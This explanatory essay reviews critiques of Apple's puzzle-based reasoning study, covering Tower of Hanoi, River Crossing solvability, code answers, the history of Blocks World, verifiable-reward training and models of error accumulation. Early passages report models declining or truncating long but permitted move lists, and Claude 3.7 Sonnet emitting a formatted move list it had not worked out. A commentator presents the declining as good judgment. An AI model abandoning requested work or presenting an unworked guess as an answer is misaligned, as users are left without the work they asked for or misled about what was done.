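Opus and Lawsen had a fallback that doesn't depend on the limit. A model may have plenty of room and still cut the list short because it is long. They quoted an output that a Twitter user had posted while repeating Apple's test: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". An automatic scorer would record this as a failure to solve the puzzle. (They also mentioned that small error rates compound over a long answer, but that would produce slips, not early endings.)

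One quoted line is weak evidence, but Chan found more by rerunning the Hanoi test with nine or more disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that doing the task by hand would take too many tokens. It gave the correct algorithm and then produced an incorrect list in the required format, without working through the moves. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, regularly declined to attempt the list in Anthropic's chat app.

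Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and read its reasoning. The model calculated that it needed 1,023 moves, called generating them all by hand "impossible" and looked for a shortcut, which it didn't find. With fewer disks, it wrote a paragraph or two about how tedious the task would be and then listed the moves anyway. Goedecke concluded that the eight-disk and ten-disk results can't be compared, because the test measures whether a model can work through the sequence up to eight or nine disks, and whether it can find a shortcut beyond that. No shortcut exists when the model has to list every move.

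This would also explain why the models' working text became shorter near the collapse. Chan considers it good judgment to avoid thousands of error-prone steps. He suspects that models learn to avoid them from training on mathematics and programming problems, where carrying out an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps is rarely a good approach.

Apple's format filter would not have separated the two kinds of failure. It may have removed outright refusals, but an answer like those Chan saw, ending in a correctly formatted list that the model hadn't worked out, would have passed the filter and counted as a failed solution.

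Early stopping plausibly explains the results at nine disks and above. It explains the results at seven and eight disks, where the collapse begins, much less well. Goedecke found that DeepSeek-R1 went through the sequence at lower disk counts, and a model that lists 40 legal moves and then an illegal one has attempted the puzzle and made a mistake.

The two shorter puzzles are a bigger problem for this account. Models collapsed on Checker Jumping with 24 moves and on River Crossing with 11, and nobody has suggested that 11 moves are too tedious to write down. In a note added to his post, Goedecke called this the best counter-argument he had received and accepted that he had focused too much on Tower of Hanoi.

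It is also unclear whether the models could have finished the long lists if they had tried. Goedecke wrote that nobody knew whether DeepSeek-R1 could complete the thousand-move sequence, though he expected that extra training or a better prompt could make a model persist. Corrêa and colleagues got a valid 1,729-step plan from a later model, GPT-5. That plan is longer than the ten-disk solution, but it is for a different puzzle.

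### River Crossing with six or more pairs

The objection that some puzzles were impossible is easier to check. Opus and Lawsen pointed out that Apple's study described River Crossing tests with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and that these puzzles have no solution.

The reason is the rule that an actor cannot be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. If a bank has any agents, every actor there must have their own agent with them. So when both banks have agents, each bank holds only complete actor-agent pairs.

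As long as agents remain on both banks, each trip can move only complete pairs, and a boat with three seats has room for one. A pair crosses, a pair has to bring the boat back, and the group gains nothing. The only way forward is to move several agents at once, either at the beginning or at the end of this phase:

1. At first, all the agents are on the left bank, and some actors have already crossed. One trip can take at most three agents over to join their actors.
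2. Someone has to bring the boat back. If agents are to stay on both banks, this has to be a complete pair, so at most two agents remain on the right.
3. The next trip has to take all the remaining agents across together, and the boat holds three.

In the river-crossing puzzle, the boat can carry three agents. If two agents are already across, the boat can bring the other three when there are five pairs. With six pairs, four agents are still waiting on the left, one more than the boat can carry. Starting over doesn't help, because the same limits apply each time.

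With a fourth seat in the boat, the puzzle has a solution for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, so each round trip moves one more pair across.

Apple's simulator accepts only a list of crossings that brings everyone to the other side. For an impossible puzzle, every answer gets zero, including the correct answer that there is no solution. Opus and Lawsen compared this to marking down a logic program for correctly reporting that a set of conditions can't all be true. They quoted no response in which a model said a puzzle was impossible, so it remains unknown how often Apple's scoring marked a right answer wrong.

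Apple may not have run the impossible version. The main text gives a boat for three whenever there are more than three pairs, but a reader of Chan's post noticed that the original appendix seemed to use this boat only for puzzles with up to five pairs. Chan, who had made the same charge as Lawsen, conceded that the researchers may have used a four-person boat for larger groups. If so, the experiment was sound but carelessly described. He also thought it possible that whoever wrote the specification knew about the limit but whoever ran the tests did not.

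Shojaee and colleagues dropped all puzzles with six or more pairs from the revised study. They explained that a four-person boat becomes the best choice at this size, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They did not say outright that the three-seat version has no solution. They kept their main result because the models were already mostly failing at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

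### What happens on solvable crossings

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles. They used Apple's prompts with small changes and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each combination of boat size and number of pairs, from 2 to 100 pairs.

With a boat that holds four, Gemini solved the puzzle reliably, even with 100 pairs. It also had little trouble with a boat that holds two, the size Apple used for two and three pairs. It succeeded least often, and wrote the most tokens, on four and five pairs with a boat that holds three.

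These results weaken the claim that reasoning models in general can't handle the rules of River Crossing. They don't show that Apple's results were wrong, because Apple didn't test Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have been better at this puzzle.

The success with 100 pairs is also less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats the solver only has to repeat one routine, taking two pairs over and bringing one pair back. After 98 round trips and a final crossing, 197 crossings in all, everyone is on the other side. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues nevertheless count this among highly complex tasks. Five pairs in a boat for three need far fewer crossings, but the solver has to find the one point at which three agents can cross together. The researchers also write in their discussion that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have more solutions and are easier, which contradicts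 the solvability rule they give earlier. The 100-pair result does show that this model could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when each followed from a simple pattern.

Wording also affected the results. Most published versions of River Crossing, an old puzzle, use jealous husbands and their wives, or missionaries and cannibals, while Apple's uses actors and agents. Chan noticed that models did much better with three pairs when he used one of the familiar names. Claude sometimes gave the right final answer without reaching it in its working text, which suggests that it had memorized a published solution. Chan also noted that solutions for three pairs are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia, so Apple's suggestion that such examples are rare on the web looks wrong.

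If a change of names turns failure into success, a low score on the version with actors and agents doesn't show that a model can't produce the solution. But if the success comes from memory, it isn't evidence of reasoning. Chan offered the observation as the best case he could make for Apple's interpretation.

### A program in place of the list

The dispute about code concerns what the puzzle should measure. Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a function in Lua, a small programming language, that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They reported "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, with answers of under 5,000 tokens. Listing every move would take more than 300,000. They gave no success rates or number of attempts, and said in a footnote that their budget did not allow enough trials for a strong statistical sample.

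The result is easy to believe, though, because the program is so short. This one does the job:

```lua
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print("disk " .. n .. ": " .. from .. " to " .. to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

The number 15 appears only in the last line of the program, so writing it for 15 disks is no harder than writing it for three. A test that accepts programs therefore loses the adjustable difficulty that made the puzzle attractive.

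Shojaee and colleagues reply that a program would hide what they want to observe. Standard programs for all these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the problem or working through its constraints. They compare their test to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand, because answers produced by software wouldn't show the teacher what the students understand. They also refer to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Finally, they ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a series of steps could be trusted to write complex code or coordinate several tools.

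For Tower of Hanoi, the exam comparison can be used on both sides of the argument. The recursive method is as well known as the program, and Apple's researchers gave it to the models in one of their experiments. A model that lists every move may therefore be following a memorized method just as much as one that writes the Lua function. A correct list is also evidence that the model can keep track of the disks over hundreds of moves, which is a real ability but a narrower one than understanding the problem.

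Their last argument is a prediction about which abilities go together, and the prediction fails on this puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models that wrote the program for 15 disks, but it could almost never list the moves for eight.

Chan questions judging a language model by itself when people use it as part of a system that can run code. He is almost certain that he could not write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without an error, and he would write a script instead. In his view, noticing that a program is the better method is part of general intelligence. He is willing to accept that models may have a real limit on executing algorithms by hand for hundreds or thousands of steps, but he considers this very different from being unable to reason in a general way. Goedecke similarly argues that many people would lose patience long before the thousandth move, and no one would conclude that they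 can't reason.

Apple's rule is reasonable for a study of what a model can do in its own working text. But it weakens the broader conclusion about barriers to generalizable reasoning, because it excludes the method a competent person would choose. The Lua test, however, covers only Tower of Hanoi, where the program needs no search. It doesn't measure whether the models could have written a correct River Crossing program, which would have to try many possible crossings and check the safety rule each time.

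Shojaee and colleagues accept that tool use becomes informative when no known program solves the problem and the model has to work one out. A puzzle with newly invented rules would meet that condition, and critics who want to test whole systems could not object to it.

### What a puzzle test should check first

Several of these disputes would not have arisen if the researchers had checked the test before running it. Opus and Lawsen recommend verifying that every puzzle has a solution. In River Crossing with six pairs, each of the 12 people is on one of two banks, and so is the boat. That makes 2^13 = 8,192 possible states, most of them illegal, and a computer can search them all almost instantly. For puzzles too large to search, the experimenter can build a solution with a known method and run it through the same simulator that will score the models.

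The experimenter can also use that reference solution to estimate how much room an answer needs, by counting its tokens with each model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and leaving space for at least one more copy in the working text. Refusals and answers that end early should go into a separate category. A scoring program may not recognise them, so someone has to read a sample of the answers, as Chan recommends for evaluations in general.

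The instructions also have to match the scoring. If a prompt requires the fewest moves but the simulator accepts any valid plan, a model that tries to follow the instruction will work on a much harder problem for no extra credit. The Blocks World prompt printed in the revised study by Shojaee and colleagues requires only a sequence of moves, which matches their simulator. Test designers who include impossible puzzles should likewise tell the model that "no solution" is an acceptable answer, and score it as one.

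Finally, when the model works as an agent that can run programs, the simulator has to run somewhere the agent can't alter it.

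## The objection that puzzles are unlike practical work and easy to train for

Even a puzzle test with none of these faults may not show whether its results matter outside the puzzle. Some critics object that practical work lacks the features that make puzzles convenient to study. They add that a program that can mark a model's answers can also be used to train the model, so a high score may only reflect practice.

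### A group trip compared with Blocks World

Suppose five friends from London, Berlin and Toronto want a long weekend together in Lisbon, and one of them asks an AI model to arrange it.

| | Blocks World | The trip |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts | The prompt gives the position of every block. | One friend's passport has expired, and nobody has noticed. |
| Uncertain outcomes | A legal move always has the same result. | A fare goes up while the group is deciding, or an airline cancels a flight. |
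| Unstated wishes | The goal covers everything the solver has to achieve. | Two friends would rather not share a room, but neither will write this in the group chat. |
| Background knowledge | Four action definitions contain all the rules. | Forty minutes is too short for a connection with a passport check. |
| Changing goals | The goal stays the same throughout. | One friend drops out, and another asks to bring a baby. |
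| Test of success | A simulator compares the final state with the goal. | One friend cares about cost and another about sleep, and they may never agree on whether the plan was good. |

In Blocks World, a fixed list of moves is enough because the solver can work out the state after every move in advance. The trip involves hidden facts and uncertain outcomes, so its plan needs branches, such as meeting in Toronto if the passport has expired. Three open questions with two possible answers each give 2^3 = 8 situations, and few people would write a separate plan for each. Most would instead ask about passports first, pay extra for tickets they can change, or book the hotel later. Blocks World has no equivalent of these steps, because no action reveals new information and keeping options open has no value.

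Robotics researchers face a similar mismatch. *Integrating Classical Planning and Real Robots in Industrial and Service Robotics Domains* (2018) lists the usual assumptions of classical planning: actions happen instantly and one at a time, in a world that is fully visible and predictable. A robot has to deal with deadlines, chance events, things it can't see, and actions that take time and overlap.

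The lack of an agreed test of success is harder to fix. A program could check that everyone arrives before dinner on Friday and pays less than €400, but someone has to choose those conditions first, and a plan could meet them all without anyone enjoying the weekend. Much of the skill in arranging a trip is finding out what the conditions should be, whereas a Blocks World prompt states them all.

Shojaee and colleagues accept much of this. They call their puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" that may not capture the variety of real-world problems or those that require a lot of knowledge. They also note that their use of simulators depends on a program being able to check each step of reasoning perfectly, which may be impossible in less structured areas. These limits weaken their suggestion of a general barrier. Failure on one kind of puzzle refutes the claim that a model can reason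 reliably about everything, but it can't show how the model reasons about other things.

### Micro-worlds in the early 1970s

The objection is about as old as the use of Blocks World in AI. In *Heuristics for the blocks world* (1987), John McCarthy, a founder of the field, recalls that Cordell Green applied general theorem-proving programs to it in 1969. The programs were so slow that Nils Nilsson and Richard Fikes invented a more restricted planning system, STRIPS, in 1971. PDDL still uses STRIPS's basic scheme of preconditions and effects. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed typed commands and answered questions about blocks and pyramids on a screen.

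Researchers called such a setting a micro-world. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Hubert Dreyfus (1998) said that people had expected to reproduce human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds. Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and James Lighthill were two of the main critics of that expectation.

Lighthill was a leading expert on fluid dynamics. McCarthy explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted Lighthill's help in deciding which AI projects to support. In his 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill promised only a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

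Lighthill observed that the robots of the day mostly played games, did puzzles and built towers of bricks. He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. In Blocks World, for example, five blocks have 501 possible arrangements on an open table, and ten blocks have almost 59 million. A program that searches through the possibilities may therefore do well in a small world and fail in a slightly larger one. He thought programs succeeded mainly where their programmers had built in a lot of knowledge about one narrow problem.

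Dreyfus thought that even unlimited computing power would not solve the problem. In *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981), he argued that a micro-world is not a small piece of the everyday world, and that researchers could not reproduce the everyday world by combining micro-worlds. Everyday things make sense to people because of human purposes and habits. A child can build with a block, share it or throw it at a brother, while a block in SHRDLU has little more than a shape, size, colour and position.

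His lecture notes mention Eugene Charniak's difficulties with language programs as an early sign of trouble. Charniak worked on children's stories, and understanding even a few lines about a birthday present requires facts the story leaves out, for example that a boy who already has a kite may not want another.

Both men were criticising a way of building AI. Winograd wrote SHRDLU's knowledge by hand, and researchers hoped to extend such programs beyond the blocks. Developers of language models instead train a model on text about almost everything, including passports and birthday presents, and other people then test it on blocks. The failure to extend the old programs is therefore poor evidence that language models will fail at practical tasks.

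The criticism of the evidence still applies, because a program can do very well in a small, fully specified world for reasons that don't help it elsewhere. With language models, poor puzzle results can also be misleading, since a model might arrange the Lisbon trip competently and still lose track of ten disks in Tower of Hanoi.

### "Blocks World Revisited" and the case for toy problems

By the 1990s, working on Blocks World had become slightly embarrassing. In a 1997 report, John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux of the Australian National University joked that they risked "being branded cranks" for studying it when everyone else in planning was obsessed with truck schedules. They quote the report on their project web page, *Blocks World*, and concede there that the domain has "little direct practical significance". They argued that researchers had to find out why planning problems are hard and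 which features sometimes make them manageable, not just complain about the difficulty. Artificial domains, they said, allow both mathematical proofs and systematic experiments.

Slaney and Thiébaux developed this defence in *Blocks World Revisited* (2001). In the abstract, they welcome the shift towards real applications but object to the "fashionable disparagement of 'toy' domains". They argue that such domains, properly approached, at least support meaningful experiments and let researchers study features important to many kinds of reasoning. They blame much of the domains' bad reputation on researchers whose superficial understanding of them led to poor experiments.

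Slaney and Thiébaux found that the best-known Blocks World problems were unusual because they had short plans and a shortest plan was easy to find. Random problems make better tests, but generating them without bias takes some care.

Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements: one with every block on the table, six with a stack of two, and six with a stack of three. Suppose a program places the blocks one at a time, in random order, and chooses each time with equal probability between the table and the top of each existing stack. It will leave all three blocks on the table in 1/6 of cases and stack all three in 1/4. If every arrangement were equally likely, those fractions would be 1/13 and 6/13. Planners tested on the program's arrangements would therefore face too many flat ones, which are easy to take apart.

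Slaney and Thiébaux published a generator that produces every arrangement of blocks with equal probability. For comparison, they also provided fast methods that could solve problems with ten thousand blocks in a second, using plans at most twice as long as necessary, and a program that found shortest plans for up to about 150 blocks. They studied which problems are hard and what structure a planner has to exploit to solve them. Apple's Blocks World test falls well short of this standard because it uses one fixed start and goal at each size.

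Their defence does not require a planner that does well on problems with blocks to do well on problems with trucks. Wheeler Ruml of the University of New Hampshire expects more of toy problems in the slides for his talk *Against State-of-the-Art Performance*. He thinks they should help researchers predict how a method will behave on new, complex problems, and that emphasising record scores discourages researchers from learning to make such predictions. By his standard, a ranking of language models on Blocks World is of little use until someone can explain the failures.

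Supporters can still argue that a puzzle isolates one ability. If a model arranges the Lisbon trip badly, it may have used an old timetable, misjudged what the friends want or failed to fit the flights together. Blocks World removes the first two possibilities. An eye chart is similar. Few people need to read rows of unrelated letters, but the result depends much more on eyesight than on vocabulary. But opticians trust the chart because they know from long experience how reading it relates to seeing elsewhere. Whether puzzle scores relate to practical performance in the same way has to be measured.

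### Planning tasks from logistics and industry

Defenders also reply that planning tests include more than toy problems, though toy problems dominated for a long time. *Benchmark Problems*, part of a study of how researchers compare planners, describes most test problems as synthetic and a few as simplified versions of realistic tasks, such as changing a flat tire, repairing a refrigerator or delivering goods. Researchers routinely included Blocks World because it was well known, its goals could interfere with each other, and its towers could always be made taller.

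Planning tests now cover a wider range of tasks. Corrêa and colleagues point to planning domains from elevator control and manufacturing, and their own tests include transport tasks. They illustrate the format with a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London. In *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011), Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues describe how they drew five domains for the fourth International Planning Competition from possible applications, including airport ground traffic, oil pipelines and restoring power after a fault.

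But a task with a practical name can still leave out the complications of real work. In the delivery example, the plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. The task file can include just a connection between the two cities, with no ferry, customs form or limit on driving hours.

Power restoration is an even clearer case, because engineers have to reroute electricity around a fault without knowing exactly what state the network is in. In a 2002 paper listed in *Selected papers on planning*, Bertoli, Cimatti, Slaney and Thiébaux write that the problem involves incomplete information about the starting state, actions with unpredictable effects, and limited observation, all in real time. The competition version by Hoffmann and colleagues was in the deterministic part of the contest, where every action has one known result. They acknowledge that adapting applications for the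 competition required simplifying them, often drastically. These tasks are more varied than Blocks World, but they share most of the features in the middle column of the trip table.

A more convincing reply is that simplified planning can be useful as part of a larger system. A robot can plan as if the world were predictable, check the result of its actions, and replan when the result differs from the prediction. Once the friends have settled their dates, budget and preferences, finding flights that fit them all is very much like a puzzle.

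Researchers can also add some of the missing features to the puzzles. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) criticises PlanBench and similar tests for using fixed sets of problems without real-time execution. Its alternative connects a model to Blocks World through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside programs. An agent that can see the result of each move has a chance to recover from mistakes. Someone still has to write down the goal, so the test leaves out unstated wishes and disagreements about what counts as success.

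### How a checker becomes a training signal

The argument about training starts from the simulator. Developers can use its verdicts as rewards, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For Blocks World, it would work like this:

1. A program generates a new puzzle.
2. The model writes several answers, for example eight.
3. The simulator gives each valid plan a reward of 1 and every other answer a reward of 0.
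4. A training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write texts like the successful ones and less likely to write texts like the failures.

The process then repeats with another puzzle, and no human has to write or mark anything. Shojaee and colleagues credit verifiable rewards with much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, one of the models whose accuracy collapsed on their puzzles.

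DeepSeek's version compares each answer with the others in its group. If an answer has reward r, the training program calculates its advantage as

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of the eight plans are valid, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each valid plan then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the valid plans more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight plans fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

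This makes an adjustable puzzle size very useful for training. If a model solves 12-block puzzles only 1 percent of the time, about 92 percent of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success. The developer can begin with four blocks, where the model sometimes succeeds, and add blocks as it improves. A program that generates new test problems can also generate unlimited training problems, and because the prompt states all the rules, the developer doesn't need an expert to provide background knowledge.

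Some test makers recommend their tasks for training as well as testing. *ProgramBench Vetted*, from the company Vetto, presents 50 programming tasks based on ProgramBench, a test that Meta released in May 2026. An agent receives a program that it can run but not read, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. Vetto recommends such tasks for training because their many automatic checks can provide frequent rewards.

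Keeping the test puzzles secret offers little protection against training for the test, because anyone can write a program that generates similar ones. A mathematics exam remains useful as long as its questions stay secret, but a developer could train a model on millions of Blocks World puzzles without using any from the test. The huge number of possible puzzles in BeyondBench doesn't prevent this kind of practice, which Srivastava and colleagues consider legitimate.

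Training a model on puzzles can be reasonable, since people also learn to plan through practice. A model trained on Blocks World may learn to keep track of consequences in general, or it may learn only a routine for blocks, which would make its higher score misleading. The score alone isn't enough to tell which it learned. Developers also seldom publish a full list of their training tasks, so outsiders usually don't know how much practice a model has had. Low scores are ambiguous too, because they may only mean that the model hasn't been trained on that puzzle.

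### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

The Lisbon trip has no simulator, so developers can't train on it in the same way. They could ask people to rate proposed trips, but ratings are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Models will therefore tend to get more practice on tasks that can be checked automatically, and tests built from those tasks may overstate progress on other tasks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, raise this concern about forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. They point out that most evaluations of progress towards that goal use tasks that are easy to verify. They agree that AI has improved rapidly on such tasks but think there is a "growing chasm" between its performance on them and on open-ended work. As early evidence, they report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.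 They plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models. They don't discuss planning puzzles, but Tower of Hanoi is among the easiest tasks to verify.

METR published related results ten days later, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article links the difference to reinforcement learning, which has driven gains in programming and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research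 direction.

These results are consistent with the argument, but they don't show that verifiability causes the gap. A research paper also takes far more work than a typical test question, and expert reviewers reject many papers written by humans. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would need comparable measurements of both kinds of task over time.

Some checkable work is practical. The programs in ProgramBench include SQLite, a widely used database, and automatic tests can measure how closely a copy matches the original. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks like the group trip, where people disagree about what a good result is. It is weaker for checkable practical work, because developers can train models on that directly too.

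## Do long solutions fail through bad reasoning or accumulated slips?

When a model's eight-disk Tower of Hanoi solution goes wrong at move 45 of 255, the model may have been unable to work out the next move, or it may have had the right method and slipped, as people do when they copy out a long number. Developers need to know the cause before they try to fix it, because poor reasoning calls for a better model, while occasional slips may only need a separate program that catches them.

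### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of what happened on the other moves. A plan of T moves then succeeds with probability p^T. If p = 0.999, or one error per thousand moves, the model has about a 77 percent chance of solving the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves. The chance falls to about 36 percent for ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, and to about 2.4 × 10^-456 for twenty disks, which take 1,048,575.

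| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | effectively 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

Even odds on 20 disks would require an error rate of about one in 1.5 million.

The middle column looks like a collapse, although nothing about the model changes from row to row. Each added disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. A steep fall in success plotted against the number of disks therefore doesn't by itself show that reasoning has stopped working.

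The squaring rule also gives a rough test. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2 percent of its attempts, so a constant error rate predicts about 3 percent success at nine disks. With that success rate, 25 attempts would all fail about 43 percent of the time. R1's collapse at nine disks is thus compatible with a constant rate of small errors.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit a constant error rate per move less well. According to Marcus, it solved the seven-disk puzzle in just under 80 percent of attempts but almost never solved the eight-disk one. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so a constant error rate would predict success in about 64 percent of attempts (80 percent squared). The model's error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

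The formula p^T assumes that every move is equally hard, whatever the size of the puzzle and wherever the move falls in the list. It also assumes that one error does not make another more likely and that errors are never corrected, although a reasoning model can sometimes correct a mistake in its working text.

On an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, a model with independent errors would have to get almost one move in four wrong to succeed only 5 percent of the time, and it would be odd to call such frequent errors slips.

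### A formula for errors that are not independent

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also attribute failures to small errors, but they don't assume the errors are independent. They report that p^T fits their measurements badly. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute each new token from a weighted combination of the earlier ones, a mechanism called attention. In a repetitive task such as Tower of Hanoi, only a few earlier tokens matter at each step, and the rest should get almost no weight.

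Raju and Netrapalli suppose that the weights are slightly off, so irrelevant tokens add a little noise. The noise grows with the length of the text, and a wrong token appears once it passes a threshold. Because the same imperfect weights are at work throughout the answer, the errors at different steps are correlated. From this they derive the accuracy on a task of length c:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

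Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. When q is a whole number, the accuracy is the probability that q random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve) have squares that average less than 1/(rc²). The noise rate is r, and q is the number of directions an error can plausibly take, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Researchers have to estimate both from data for each model and each prompt.

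The Hanoi prompt asked for the first c moves of the ten-disk puzzle, so the answer grew with c while the number of disks stayed the same. To keep models from reciting a memorised solution, Raju and Netrapalli also numbered the disks in random order, so the smallest might be disk 0 and the next smallest disk 7.

The prompt supplied a complete method too. To find which disk moves at step n, the model writes n in binary and looks for the rightmost 1. Step 12 is 1100 in binary. The rightmost 1 is the third digit from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk travels around the pegs in one fixed direction. The model had nothing left to plan, but accuracy still fell towards zero as c grew.

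The table gives the fitted values. The last column is the length at which the formula puts accuracy at about 60 percent.

| Model | r | q | Length 1/√r, in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00088 | 3.4 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00026 | 3.2 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.000075 | 3.0 | 115 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the formula gives 99 percent at 58 moves, 61 percent at 115 and 14 percent at 231. Independent errors that also gave 61 percent at 115 moves would give 78 percent at 58 and 37 percent at 231. The formula's curve stays flat for longer and then drops faster, which is closer to what people mean by a collapse.

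Raju and Netrapalli tested three models on eight tasks, including list reversal and several kinds of arithmetic, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well in almost every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model switched methods depending on the length of the numbers. The formula fitted again when the prompt imposed one digit-by-digit procedure. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that models collapse on Tower of Hanoi because small random errors accumulate, not because their reasoning fails.

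A good fit is limited evidence for the mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can match many smooth declines, and a version in which the noise grows more slowly with length fitted about equally well. A more direct test changed the multiplication prompt to make the model label each digit with its place, which should help attention find the right digit. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary one.

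The formula's fitted values also don't carry over to Apple's version of the puzzle. For DeepSeek-R1, the formula predicts about 0.2 percent accuracy on a 255-move list, but R1 scored 18.2 percent on Apple's eight-disk puzzle. Familiar disk numbers may have helped R1 there, or the binary method may be harder to follow than the usual one. The experiment shows that accuracy can collapse when no planning is needed, but not whether planning also fails when the prompt doesn't supply a method.

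### What the temperature-zero runs rule out

Shojaee and colleagues had already tested one version of the slip explanation. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Over thousands of tokens, a few unlucky draws could ruin an otherwise sound answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which rules out unlucky draws.

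Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 this way on all four puzzles, and it still collapsed. In Tower of Hanoi it failed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with random draws. In Blocks World it failed at four blocks. With random draws, it had solved 44.1 percent of four-block puzzles and had not collapsed until 30 blocks. They concluded that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse.

This conclusion is reasonable for unlucky draws, but it doesn't apply to the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arise earlier, in the calculation that produces the probabilities. If that calculation ranks a wrong token highest, the model will always choose that token at temperature zero.

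Apple used one fixed puzzle at each size, so repeated attempts at temperature zero should produce nearly the same text. The eight-disk result therefore provides little more evidence than a single attempt, and about 82 percent of single attempts failed anyway with random draws.

### A million moves without an error

If slips are the problem, an engineer can try to catch them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a long working text. It produced all 1,048,575 moves correctly. For each move, it works like this:

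1. A program sends the model a fresh prompt with the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current state. The model returns one move and the state that results from it.
2. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It collects further replies to the same prompt and counts identical ones as votes, until one answer leads every other by k votes.
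4. It accepts that answer and puts the new state into the next prompt.

The program checks that each of the 20 disks appears exactly once in the new state. It does not check that the move is legal, and it has no answer key.

Voting helps least when all wrong replies agree with each other. Each vote then goes to the right answer with probability p or to the single wrong answer with probability 1 − p. A sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains w wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Changing every right vote to wrong and every wrong vote to right gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k).

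The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the total chances of the two outcomes have the same ratio. One of the answers eventually wins, so the chances add up to 1, which gives

P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

This is the formula that Meyerson and colleagues use. The chance of completing a plan of T moves is this probability to the power T. For p = 0.99 and 20 disks:

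| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | effectively 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | effectively 0 |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely and requires few extra replies. With k = 4, the program needs slightly more than four valid replies per move on average. Meyerson and colleagues give a formula for the smallest k that reaches a chosen level of reliability. For 95 percent reliability at p = 0.99, it gives k = 4, which agrees with the table.

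The actual run needed only k = 3, because GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than this example assumes. Among replies of normal length, about one in a thousand was wrong. An error rate of one in 270 would have been low enough for a 95 percent chance of success with k = 3.

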